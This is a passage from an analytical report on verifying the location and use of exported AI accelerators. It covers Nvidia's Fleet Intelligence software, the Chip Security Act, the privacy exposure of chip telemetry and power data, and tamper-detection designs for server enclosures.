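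The software is more useful when combined with inspections. Enrolling a fleet would give BIS a current inventory of the site, which it usually lacks. An inspector could pick servers from the dashboard at random, find them in the racks, and switch one off to see whether it disappears from the dashboard. Replicas like those in the Supermicro case would fail this test. A provider that had enrolled chips it no longer held would also have left a false record that investigators could use.

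Many smugglers may never encounter the tool, because the requirement applies to neoclouds, while the routes that C4ADS traced included research institutions and shell companies. The tool also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without moving any hardware, which is why the Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

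### What Nvidia has told Congress

In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the bill's anti-smuggling requirements, but had never put this in writing. MIT Technology Review published his account, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) summarised it. Nvidia did not respond to questions about the account. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

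In public, the industry was more doubtful. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Both positions could be sincere, since something can be feasible for one company and still be untested worldwide. But three months before the association objected, Nvidia had announced software that could estimate which country a chip was in.

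Jensen Huang has changed his view of the smuggling itself more clearly. In May 2025 he told reporters there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Around the start of November 2026 he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at the cloud company Megaspeed. In his Senate testimony a month later, he acknowledged the smuggling and the blocked inspections of Megaspeed's shipments, and called the supply chain too complicated to track, The Korea Times reports.

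In his prepared statement for the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*. He did not say that Nvidia could find a chip whose holder was hiding it. This is consistent with how the software works and with what Foster says he heard, because meeting the bill's requirements may not require the ability to find every chip.

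Nvidia's physical checks came up in private House interviews that week. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China and a critic of Nvidia, said that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, knew of no post-shipment checks on H200 chips sold to China under licence. Moolenaar also said that Huang had softened his opposition to anti-diversion laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

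### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025 with Foster as co-lead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, lists a companion Senate bill from Tom Cotton, also a Republican.

The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), covered advanced AI chips and the computers containing them, as defined by existing export-control categories. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that these products include a way to verify their location, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate". Products would have needed this mechanism before they were exported, re-exported to another country or transferred within a foreign country, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

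Under the bill, a licensed exporter would also have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a product was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user. It would also have to report credible information about tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the location check.

Later versions allowed more ways to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed that July, lists periodic on-site audits and timing checks by a trusted landmark server. It would also accept periodic certificates from American companies that all their chips are accounted for, if the Commerce Department is satisfied that the companies keep secure control of the hardware. This last option would suit a large American cloud provider running its own data centre abroad.

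The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 was similarly flexible. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the mechanisms could include on-site audits, location trackers or legal attestations (formal statements by a person or company, not signatures from a chip). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the bill accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms and does not force companies to add tracking technology. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the reporting rules, and could waive parts of the regulations if they threatened American competitiveness.

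An exporter might therefore comply without collecting location data from the chip itself. Some options are much easier to evade than others. The Supermicro defendants allegedly deceived auditors with false leases and replica servers, and a signed statement from the buyer would have been even easier to fake. Infobae cites MIT Technology Review's view that a signal from the chip is the hardest option to evade, and a September finding by Georgetown's CSET that it is also the cheapest.

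The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against theft, misuse and unauthorised transfer, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In the original version, this provision raised the possibility of kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted in August 2025 that the bill did not rule them out. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not require remote shut-off, and Infobae likewise describes a law that could locate diverted chips but not disable them. On that reading, the bill also would not require geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

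The budget office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Their work would include writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. That would leave little time for visiting data centres, so companies would presumably do most of the checking.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its supporters have since attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

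On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval negotiators needed. She says the text changed little in the final negotiations and would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 5 December, Congress had yet to pass the defence bill and the president had yet to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for the past half century.

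Fleet Intelligence looks well suited to the inventory option, but the Commerce Department would decide whether it was good enough. If the department accepted the tool without attestation or inspections, customers could meet the requirement with data they were able to falsify.

### The case for and against

Supporters point to weak enforcement today. Transformer describes a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible because BIS has few staff and has to follow shipments through many companies and countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants every chip that leaves the country tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". The CAIS Action Fund argues that this would need little new technology, because chips already report their temperature and power use, and a location check could use the same data stream. Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security,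 according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

Google's example shows that tracking works when the chips' owner wants to know where they are. An exporter has the harder task of tracking chips that belong to someone else, who may be trying to deceive it.

The trade associations want years of further review before the law requires tracking. Their objection that timing checks are untested at scale is weaker against the current bill, because a company that can't make them work could use audits or inventories instead. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool abroad also makes it harder to argue that tracking is unworkable.

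Cost is a more lasting concern. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the bill could add to Nvidia's compliance costs. The budget office estimated costs only for companies that don't need an export licence but would have to give BIS information on request. It expects these costs to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a major burden on business, because the companies should already have the information. Licensed exporters' costs depend on which mechanisms the Commerce Department accepts.

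Honest customers also bear some of the burden. Rudometkin worried about "vilifying an entire region" when discussing the new remote-access rules, and tracking could have a similar effect if it applied mainly to Southeast Asia. But it could also help honest customers show that they still have their chips. Nvidia's other objections concern backdoors and kill switches, which the current bill would not require.

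### Foster's proposal for licensed chips

Foster has wanted to go further from the start. In May 2025, shortly before the Chip Security Act appeared, he was planning a bill to track AI chips and stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. It would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. Foster said tracking technology already existed, but PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* noted that this did not necessarily apply to disabling chips.

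The Chip Security Act adopted the tracking but not the ban on chips starting without a licence. Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Fleet Intelligence could not enforce this because its agent only reads data and the customer can remove it. The check would have to run in the chip's own hardware or firmware, where the customer could not easily bypass it.

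## What tracking data reveals and to whom

Data that helps a verifier find smuggled chips can also reveal where honest owners' chips are, how many there are and what they are doing. The manufacturer, a foreign government and anyone who breaks into either one's computers could see this data.

### What open monitoring tools gave away

Many operators monitor their servers with an Nvidia tool called DCGM Exporter. In four scans between March and May 2026, the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers where operators had left this tool open to the internet without a password. The exposed data covered over 12,000 GPUs worth about $100 million, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Anyone could read each GPU's model, unique identifier, temperature, power use,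 memory use and errors.

Unique identifiers let an outsider count the chips in a cluster without duplicates and recognise a chip that later turns up elsewhere. The load on the chips shows how heavily the owner is using them. The Vanguard USA reports that nearly 60% of the GPUs were idle when Lava looked. A single reading reveals little, but repeated readings would show when a large job started and when an outage stopped it.

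Configuration data is most useful to someone planning a break-in. A second exposed tool, Node Exporter, gave details of servers and their network equipment. One reply was enough to identify a Dell server's model, operating system and firmware versions. Lava researcher Michael Katchinskiy pointed out that an attacker who knows the exact versions can go straight to their known vulnerabilities.

A serial number reveals little unless someone can look it up. Bloomberg found a GB300 rack that a Chinese company had offered as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Its reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. A competitor could use the same kind of database to identify an honest company's suppliers.

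The address of a big commercial data centre is often public. Location is much more sensitive when the owner is a military or intelligence service, or when the location links an organisation to a building it has never acknowledged. Network delay gives only a rough position, but an outsider can measure it on any server that answers pings. Tracing the route these pings take could also reveal the site's internet providers.

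### Reading a training run from its power use

When chips train a large model, they compute together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that read a data centre's electricity supply at least twice a second. From five minutes of data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They have not tested it on a real data centre, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites power swings of tens of megawatts during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, when many chips started or paused together.

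Readings from the chips themselves can also reveal whether they are being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They call the method privacy-preserving because it doesn't access the model's weights or training data. But it can still reveal that a company has started a long training run, which may itself be a trade secret.

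Fleet Intelligence collects several of these readings. How much Nvidia could infer about a customer's work would depend partly on how often the agent reports. One average per minute would hide the one-second rhythm but still show how hard the chips were working.

Temperature largely follows power, so it reveals little more about the workload than power data does, but it does reveal cooling problems. Jacobs describes how Nvidia's software finds hot spots and poor airflow. The same information would also help a saboteur choose where to cause a failure.

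Sometimes the observer is another customer. Cloud companies can divide one GPU between several users, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, and each user can read them without administrator rights. *Energon* (2025) describes using these readings to infer the architecture of a model that another user is running on the same GPU.

AI training is hard to hide from a power meter. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still identified at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power to train a model equally well. This helps a verifier, but it also makes it hard for an honest company to keep its training schedule private from someone who can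 read its meter.

### Registries and radio tags

The chip registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose would be as useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence service as to investigators. If it also recorded locations, it would show where the most valuable hardware is and how much each site holds. Thieves could look for small sites with weak security, and a hostile military could use it to choose targets.

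Avellar and Grunewald's inspection procedure would also collect rack maps, staff names and location-tagged photographs, and the photographs would go into a BIS database. They describe BIS's technology as outdated, which makes it worrying to keep such records there. BIS could store locations separately from owners' names so that one break-in would not expose both, but investigators would then need access to two systems to follow up on a suspicious chip.

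Radio tags give information to people nearby. Someone in a van outside a warehouse could count the Bluetooth tags inside and tell when a delivery arrives. If the tags keep the same identifiers, a receiver elsewhere could recognise the shipment and reveal its route. Changing the identifiers prevents this, but the person in the van can still count the tags.

Passive tags have a shorter range, but standard supply-chain tags often encode the manufacturer and type of product, so a thief with a reader at a loading bay could tell a crate of accelerators from a crate of cables. Tags that answer only authorised readers are safer, but every legitimate site then needs a reader with the right key, and a thief could steal one of those readers.

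### Ten kilobytes from an isolated data centre

Some data centres have no outside connection because their owners want to make it as hard as possible for data to leave. A mechanism that requires regular messages to a regulator weakens this protection, even if the messages are supposed to be harmless.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a design in which security blocks inside each chip generate random nonces, which the owner sends out to obtain a licence to keep operating. A request contains about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and the paper acknowledges that this could raise concerns about data theft at isolated sites.

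Random numbers look just like encrypted data. If someone had tampered with the chip's design, the chip could send encrypted secrets in place of nonces, and a guard inspecting the message would see nothing wrong. At 10 kilobytes per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send out 1 gigabyte in each round of requests. At two rounds a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 500 days. But a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only the encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long and would fit in the space of two nonces.

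One of the proposal's alternative designs, which builds each nonce from the block's identity number and a counter that goes up with every licence, would make this easier to prevent. An owner who knew the identity numbers could work out what each message should contain and stop any that differed. The drawback for the verifier is that the counter depends on permanent memory that needs an outside voltage source to write to it. An attacker who disabled that source could perhaps stop the counter and reuse an old licence.

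A signed location reply is usually less than a hundred bytes if it contains only the signature. A compromised chip could still hide a few bytes of data in the random value that some common signature schemes include. Schemes that allow only one valid signature for each message prevent this.

### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful accelerator that the company had designed to sell in China within American export limits. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume those sales about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News.

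The regulator told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 and submit supporting documents, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's reasons, which were that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not usually considered a penalty under Chinese law.

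Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In a later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that built-in controls would be a gift to hackers, and distinguished them from optional software that customers install and control themselves.

Neither of the regulator's reasons is evidence of a backdoor in the H20. A bill in Congress shows what some politicians want future chips to do, and the regulator gave no technical finding, such as a hidden command or unexplained traffic from a chip, to support its claim about mature technology. The claim was partly right about what was possible, since Nvidia was privately demonstrating location software by that December. But that software was an optional program for customers to install, not a secret function already in the chip. Nvidia's denial doesn't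 prove there is no backdoor either. Outsiders would need to examine the chip and its firmware to gain much confidence, and even then they could miss something.

The suspicion may have cost Nvidia sales anyway. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had urged a range of companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. The summons may not have been the main cause, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. TRT World reports that when President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, analysts doubted Beijing would let companies buy it.

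### Does required tracking make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argues that a tracking mechanism gives attackers a new target. Nvidia sells the same chips to the United States and its allies, so a flaw in the mechanism could expose the location of chips in their military and government systems. Older chips might keep the flaw for years.

The group compares this with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

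The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip was meant to let the authorities read private messages, whereas a location ping reveals nothing about the owner's data or what the AI chip is computing. The fund adds that operators already collect power readings, which reveal more than an approximate location.

This answers the worry about spying well, but the worry about hacking less well, because software that handles harmless messages can still have a dangerous flaw. DCGM Exporter only reads data, yet Lava found that strangers could send it enough requests to use up its memory and crash it, and perhaps slow the AI work on the same server. Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and has fixed it. The case also supports the fund's point that operators already take such risks for their own convenience. A program that only signed location challenges, and accepted them only from approved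 landmarks, would give attackers much less to exploit than a general monitoring tool.

### Ways to reveal less

A verifier checking for smuggling may need to know only whether a chip is in a permitted region. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a secure processor next to each accelerator. The processor could prove that the chip was in a permitted region without giving its exact position, or delay its replies to make the position less precise. At fibre speed, five extra milliseconds would add 500 km to the radius of the circle around a landmark within which the chip could be, so the verifier might no longer be able to rule out that a chip near a border was in a forbidden country. A verifier that learned only that chips were in a permitted region would also miss the transfer of a thousand chips from one Malaysian company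 to another, which could be the first step in smuggling them out.

Fleet Intelligence reassures customers in a different way, by using an open-source, read-only agent, but customers can't tell from the published code what happens to their data in Nvidia's cloud. The drawbacks for the verifier are that a smuggler can study the code to write a more convincing fake agent, and that a read-only agent can't stop a stolen chip from working.

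A verifier can sometimes collect less data with little loss of accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, and keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference. Discarding the rest is sensible because other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the designs and weights of models. The chip's own readings would be less intrusive than a probe, but the operator could forge them. The verifier's own probe is more trustworthy but probably requires continuous monitoring on site.

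Someone other than the government could hold the records. The CAIS Action Fund says that under the Chip Security Act, location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But the fund quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Independent auditors would have less of a conflict of interest, although BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting them. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find an organisation that rival states all trusted. They want the secure processor to take that role. Any state could inspect its design, but the processor would have to resist tampering by the state that had the chip.

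Deleting records quickly limits what a thief can steal, but smuggling can take a long time to discover, as Gigabyte's shipment to Malaysia suggests. If the verifier had deleted location data after 90 days, it would have had no data from the weeks after delivery. As a compromise, the owner could keep the detailed records while the verifier keeps only a cryptographic hash of each one. The owner could not change a record without detection, but could still claim to have lost it.

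## Detecting that an enclosure has been opened

A server can stay in the right building and respond to its landmark on time even after someone has opened it and attached a probe. Detecting the intrusion requires a sensor inside the casing. Most experience with such sensors comes from hardware security modules, small protected computers that banks and cloud companies use to store cryptographic keys. Accelerators are harder to enclose, mainly because they give off much more heat.

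### Lid switches

The simplest sensor is a switch that the lid holds closed. Lifting the lid opens the switch and stops the current, which triggers an alarm. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a security module with tamper switches on its removable lid, a holographic seal, and baffles behind the air vents to block tools. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar switch that erases the keys in the module behind Amazon's key-management service.

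A lid switch detects only the opening of the lid, so it may miss an intruder who drills through a side wall. The owner of the Entrust module can also turn tamper detection off and on again. This is convenient for a bank guarding its own keys, but it means an export-control agency that suspects the owner can't rely on the detection.

### Conductive meshes

A mesh extends the alarm to the whole surface. The manufacturer wraps the hardware in a foil carrying a long, fine, zigzagging wire, and a small circuit keeps measuring the wire's resistance. The resistance jumps if someone cuts the wire and drops if a tool bridges two neighbouring loops, because the current then takes a shorter path. Other designs measure capacitance (how much charge the conductors store at a given voltage), which changes when someone bends the foil or brings metal close to it. The circuit raises an alarm when the reading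 leaves a permitted range.

That range must be wide enough to allow for temperature changes. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a 20-degree change shifts the reading by about 8% without any tampering. Designers can cancel much of this shift by comparing two wires that warm up together.

The spacing of the wires matters too, because a probe thinner than the gap might slip between them. Finer meshes catch smaller tools but are harder to make. According to CircuitNet, IBM developed the packaging for one of its modules with the materials company Gore. Staat and colleagues describe IBM's manufacturing process as involving intricate steps and intensive quality control. They add that nobody can open a mesh for repairs and seal it again.

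### Casings that generate the key

A mesh can also serve as a physically unclonable function (PUF), a hardware fingerprint of the casing. The mesh's capacitance varies slightly from place to place because of manufacturing differences. When the device starts up, a circuit measures these variations and calculates a secret key from them, so the device doesn't have to store the key while it is off. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer reproduce the key.

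The main advantage of this protection is that it needs no battery, so it would keep working in a crate of switched-off servers, where most electronic safeguards stop working. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists some drawbacks. Generating the key might take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond in milliseconds, so a running machine would probably need both protections. The device also has to send the key along internal wires each time it uses the key, and an intruder who reached those wires without damaging the casing might be able to read it. The remedy is to arrange the casing so that every route to the wires goes through the part that generates the key.

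### Light, temperature and voltage

Other sensors detect the side effects of an attack. The inside of a sealed case is dark, so a light sensor raises an alarm when light gets in. Temperature sensors detect cold as well as heat, because many memory chips keep their contents longer after a power cut when very cold, which could give an attacker time to read them. Voltage sensors detect abnormal levels and sudden dips or spikes, since a well-timed disturbance can make a chip accept firmware that its manufacturer never signed. Some modules also have X-ray sensors.

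Temperature changes are hard to interpret as signs of tampering in an AI server, because a chip also heats up quickly when it starts a large job. Sensing unusual cold would probably cause fewer false alarms than sensing rapid warming. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests spreading sensors around the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one component. But a single faulty sensor could then trigger the response.

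AMD has announced processors with a sensor built into the package. Most high-performance chips sit face down, with bare silicon on top. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who removes the lid can observe the transistors through the back of the chip or disturb them with a laser. AMD's Versal TR devices have a second piece of silicon bonded across the whole back, which monitors for attacks and stops the chip from booting if this second piece is removed, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. Samples are due in the second half of 2027.

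The Versal TR devices are for defence systems, data-centre networking and similar uses, not for training large models. Heat leaves a large accelerator through the back of the chip, so a protective layer there would have to conduct more than 1,000 watts to the cooling plate.

### Radio waves inside a running server

Staat and colleagues looked for a sensor that could cover a whole server without wrapping it in foil. A metal case reflects radio waves, so a signal between two antennas inside it takes many paths, bouncing off walls, circuit boards and cables. Moving a cable or inserting a needle changes some of those reflections, and therefore the received signal.

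The monitor first records how strongly each frequency gets through while the case is intact. If *H*₀(*f*) is the recorded strength at frequency *f*, and *H*(*f*) is the strength in a later measurement, the difference between them is

*d*(*f*) = 1 − 2*H*(*f*)*H*₀(*f*) / (*H*(*f*)² + *H*₀(*f*)²)

The value of *d* is 0 if the two strengths are equal, 0.2 if the strength doubles, and about 0.8 if it grows tenfold. It depends only on the ratio of the two strengths, so faint frequencies count as much as strong ones. The monitor averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

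For most of their tests, Staat and colleagues connected two antennas to a vector network analyser, a laboratory instrument that took measurements at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. A robot lowered metal needles through small holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box 60 cm long, a needle 0.3 mm thick became noticeable at a depth of about 10 mm. The system could reliably detect a needle 0.1 mm thick at a depth of 16 mm.

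A harder test used a working Dell PowerEdge 2850, a 19-inch rack server about 9 cm high. Plugging it in started the power supply fans and shifted the readings sharply. Booting it started the main cooling fans and shifted the readings again. The threshold therefore had to allow for harmless variation caused by the fans and the changing temperature.

To reduce this variation, the researchers took 300 readings from the untouched server under changing loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. The robot then repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm over ten days, while the processors cycled between idle and full load about every three hours. The researchers set the threshold just high enough that no reading from the untouched server would have raised an alarm. At that threshold, the laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending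 on the time. Commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

The 117 positions were favourable, though. A needle could enter the case through 170 of the holes, but about 50 of these led to areas that the two antennas covered poorly. Extra antennas might fix that. The method is also weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall (roughly 1 to 4 cm at these frequencies), which is a harder problem. The server's main circuit board is near the bottom of the case, so someone coming in from below might escape detection.

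Speed is another limit. An alarm would take about 2.5 seconds because the system averaged ten readings of a quarter of a second each, though Staat and colleagues had not tried to make it fast. They also tested only metal needles, and an object containing less metal might be harder to detect.

A ten-day test on one server can't show how rare false alarms would be in a large fleet. Even one false alarm per server per year would mean about 27 a day across 10,000 servers. The processor temperature varied by more than 20 degrees during the test, but the server stayed in one place. Transport by truck and aircraft would add vibration, shocks and much larger temperature changes. Ageing could also make the readings drift.

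A big practical advantage of radio sensing over a mesh is that a technician can open the server, repair it, close it and record a new reference. But an intruder with the same authority could record a reference with a probe already in place, so someone the verifier trusts would have to control the recording.

### A programmable reflector

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a reflector that changes the echoes inside the case. The reflector is a circuit board with 64 elements, each of which can reflect a radio wave unchanged or inverted. They installed it in a working desktop computer and had a robot lower a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into each of 250 holes.

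One aim was to use less of the radio spectrum, because the original method spreads its signal over 7 GHz, which could interfere with other services and break radio regulations. The system detected the needle in every hole when it used all 7 GHz, but missed 77% of the needles when it used only 20 MHz with the reflector in a fixed position. Across 50 random reflector patterns at the same frequency, it missed between 36% and 70%. The pattern that made the received signal weakest gave one of the better results, because a weak signal means that many reflections are cancelling out, and even a thin needle can disrupt the cancellation.

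The reflector helped much more with the fan. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues searched for a pattern that kept the signal steady while a fan was running, then compared it with random patterns. The table gives the results with the fan on.

| Reflector pattern | Threshold set with the fan | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | off | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random (average) | on | 0% | 77.0% |
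| Tuned to the fan | off | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned to the fan | on | 0% | 22.8% |

With random patterns, the system either raised an alarm most of the time or missed most of the needles. Tuning the reflector almost removed the fan's effect without noticeably creating a new blind spot near the fan. The system still missed about a fifth of the needles, roughly as many as with the fan off.

The 2.4% false-alarm rate is for each measurement, so a monitor that measured once a second would raise a false alarm about every 42 seconds. The zero in the last row is more promising, but it comes from too few measurements to show that the system could run for a year without a mistake.

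The reflector also makes the sensor harder to deceive, as long as its pattern stays secret. An attacker with an exact replica of the computer could work out how a needle would change the signal, then transmit a second signal to cancel the change. In simulations based on the measured data, this worked when the attacker knew the reflector pattern. When the pattern was secret, the attacker had to use an average correction, and fewer than 10% of the needles went undetected at the frequencies where the reflector had the most effect.

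Neither experiment included an AI server. Liquid cooling would remove some of the fans, but the metal plates and pipes packed into the tray might create more places that radio waves barely reach.

### Getting the heat out

A security module on an expansion card typically gives off a few tens of watts at most, which can escape through a sealed metal case. According to EE World's *What are the thermal and reliability failure points in AI hardware?*, an accelerator gave off about 106 watts in 2010, and Nvidia's GH200 module reached 1,000 watts in 2023. The newer B200 reaches 1,200 watts, so four in one tray produce 4,800 watts. Removing that much heat with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 7 litres a minute, and the pipes into the enclosure have to be large enough to carry that flow.

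The protective layer can go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin, conduct heat well and survive repeated heating. EE World explains that the silicon, copper and moulding compound in a chip package expand at different rates, which can warp the package and crack its connections. A fine mesh bonded to the chip would be under similar stress, and a crack in it would look like an attack.

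Putting the layer outside the cooling plate avoids this, but then the coolant has to pass through the layer. For air cooling, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. A closed loop inside the enclosure could instead transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no coolant would have to enter, though a leak inside would then be difficult to repair.

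### Chip, tray, rack or room

A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. It could use the standard dimensions of a tray or rack, and the manufacturer wouldn't have to change the accelerator. But it gives an intruder more surface to search for a flaw, and one successful break-in exposes everything inside.

A larger enclosure also contains more parts that can fail. At the replacement rate of about 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, the chance that at least one accelerator will need replacing rises quickly with the size of the enclosure.

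| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Chance of at least one replacement in five years | Links outside the enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 2% | Every connection to the rest of the server |
| Tray | 4 | 9% | Cables to other trays and the network |
| Rack | 72 | 80% | Cables leaving the rack |
| Room | 10,000 | Practically certain | Cables leaving the building |

These figures cover only accelerators, but a rack also contains drives, pumps, network cards and power supplies. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

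One solution is to seal spare accelerators inside the enclosure. A rack with 72 accelerators would need an average of 1.6 replacements in five years, so three spares would be enough in about nine racks out of ten. This suits Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where every chip connects through central switches. It is harder with Google's AI chips, which pass data to their neighbours in a grid, because traffic has to go around a dead chip.

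A chip-sized enclosure rarely needs opening, and tampering with the circuits inside would probably take expensive laboratory tools. But every wire leaving the enclosure is exposed, so the chip has to encrypt everything it sends. The chip maker therefore has to build in chip-level protection. Petrie and Aarne estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips with new hardware features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier AI work, counting from when the manufacturer starts work on the features.

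At the other extreme, the whole data centre can serve as the enclosure, with guards, cameras and door alarms as its sensors. Technicians can then repair anything, but they all work inside the protected boundary. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues calls for secure buildings, shielded racks and tamper protection in the accelerators themselves. The tamper protection has to cover every place where sensitive data exists unencrypted, including the compute cores. The draft leaves the choice of sensors to each organisation.

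An enclosure does not protect against tampering that happened before it was closed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other safeguard. The draft would therefore require protection during design and manufacture, and physical inspection of critical components before first use, for example with X-rays or electrical tests.

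### What FIPS 140 certifies

Buyers of security modules usually rely on FIPS 140, the US government standard that laboratories test the modules against. It has four levels. Level 1 requires ordinary production-quality parts and no special physical protection. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that show damage. Level 3 requires the module to detect someone opening its covers or doors and erase its secrets. Level 4 requires it to detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

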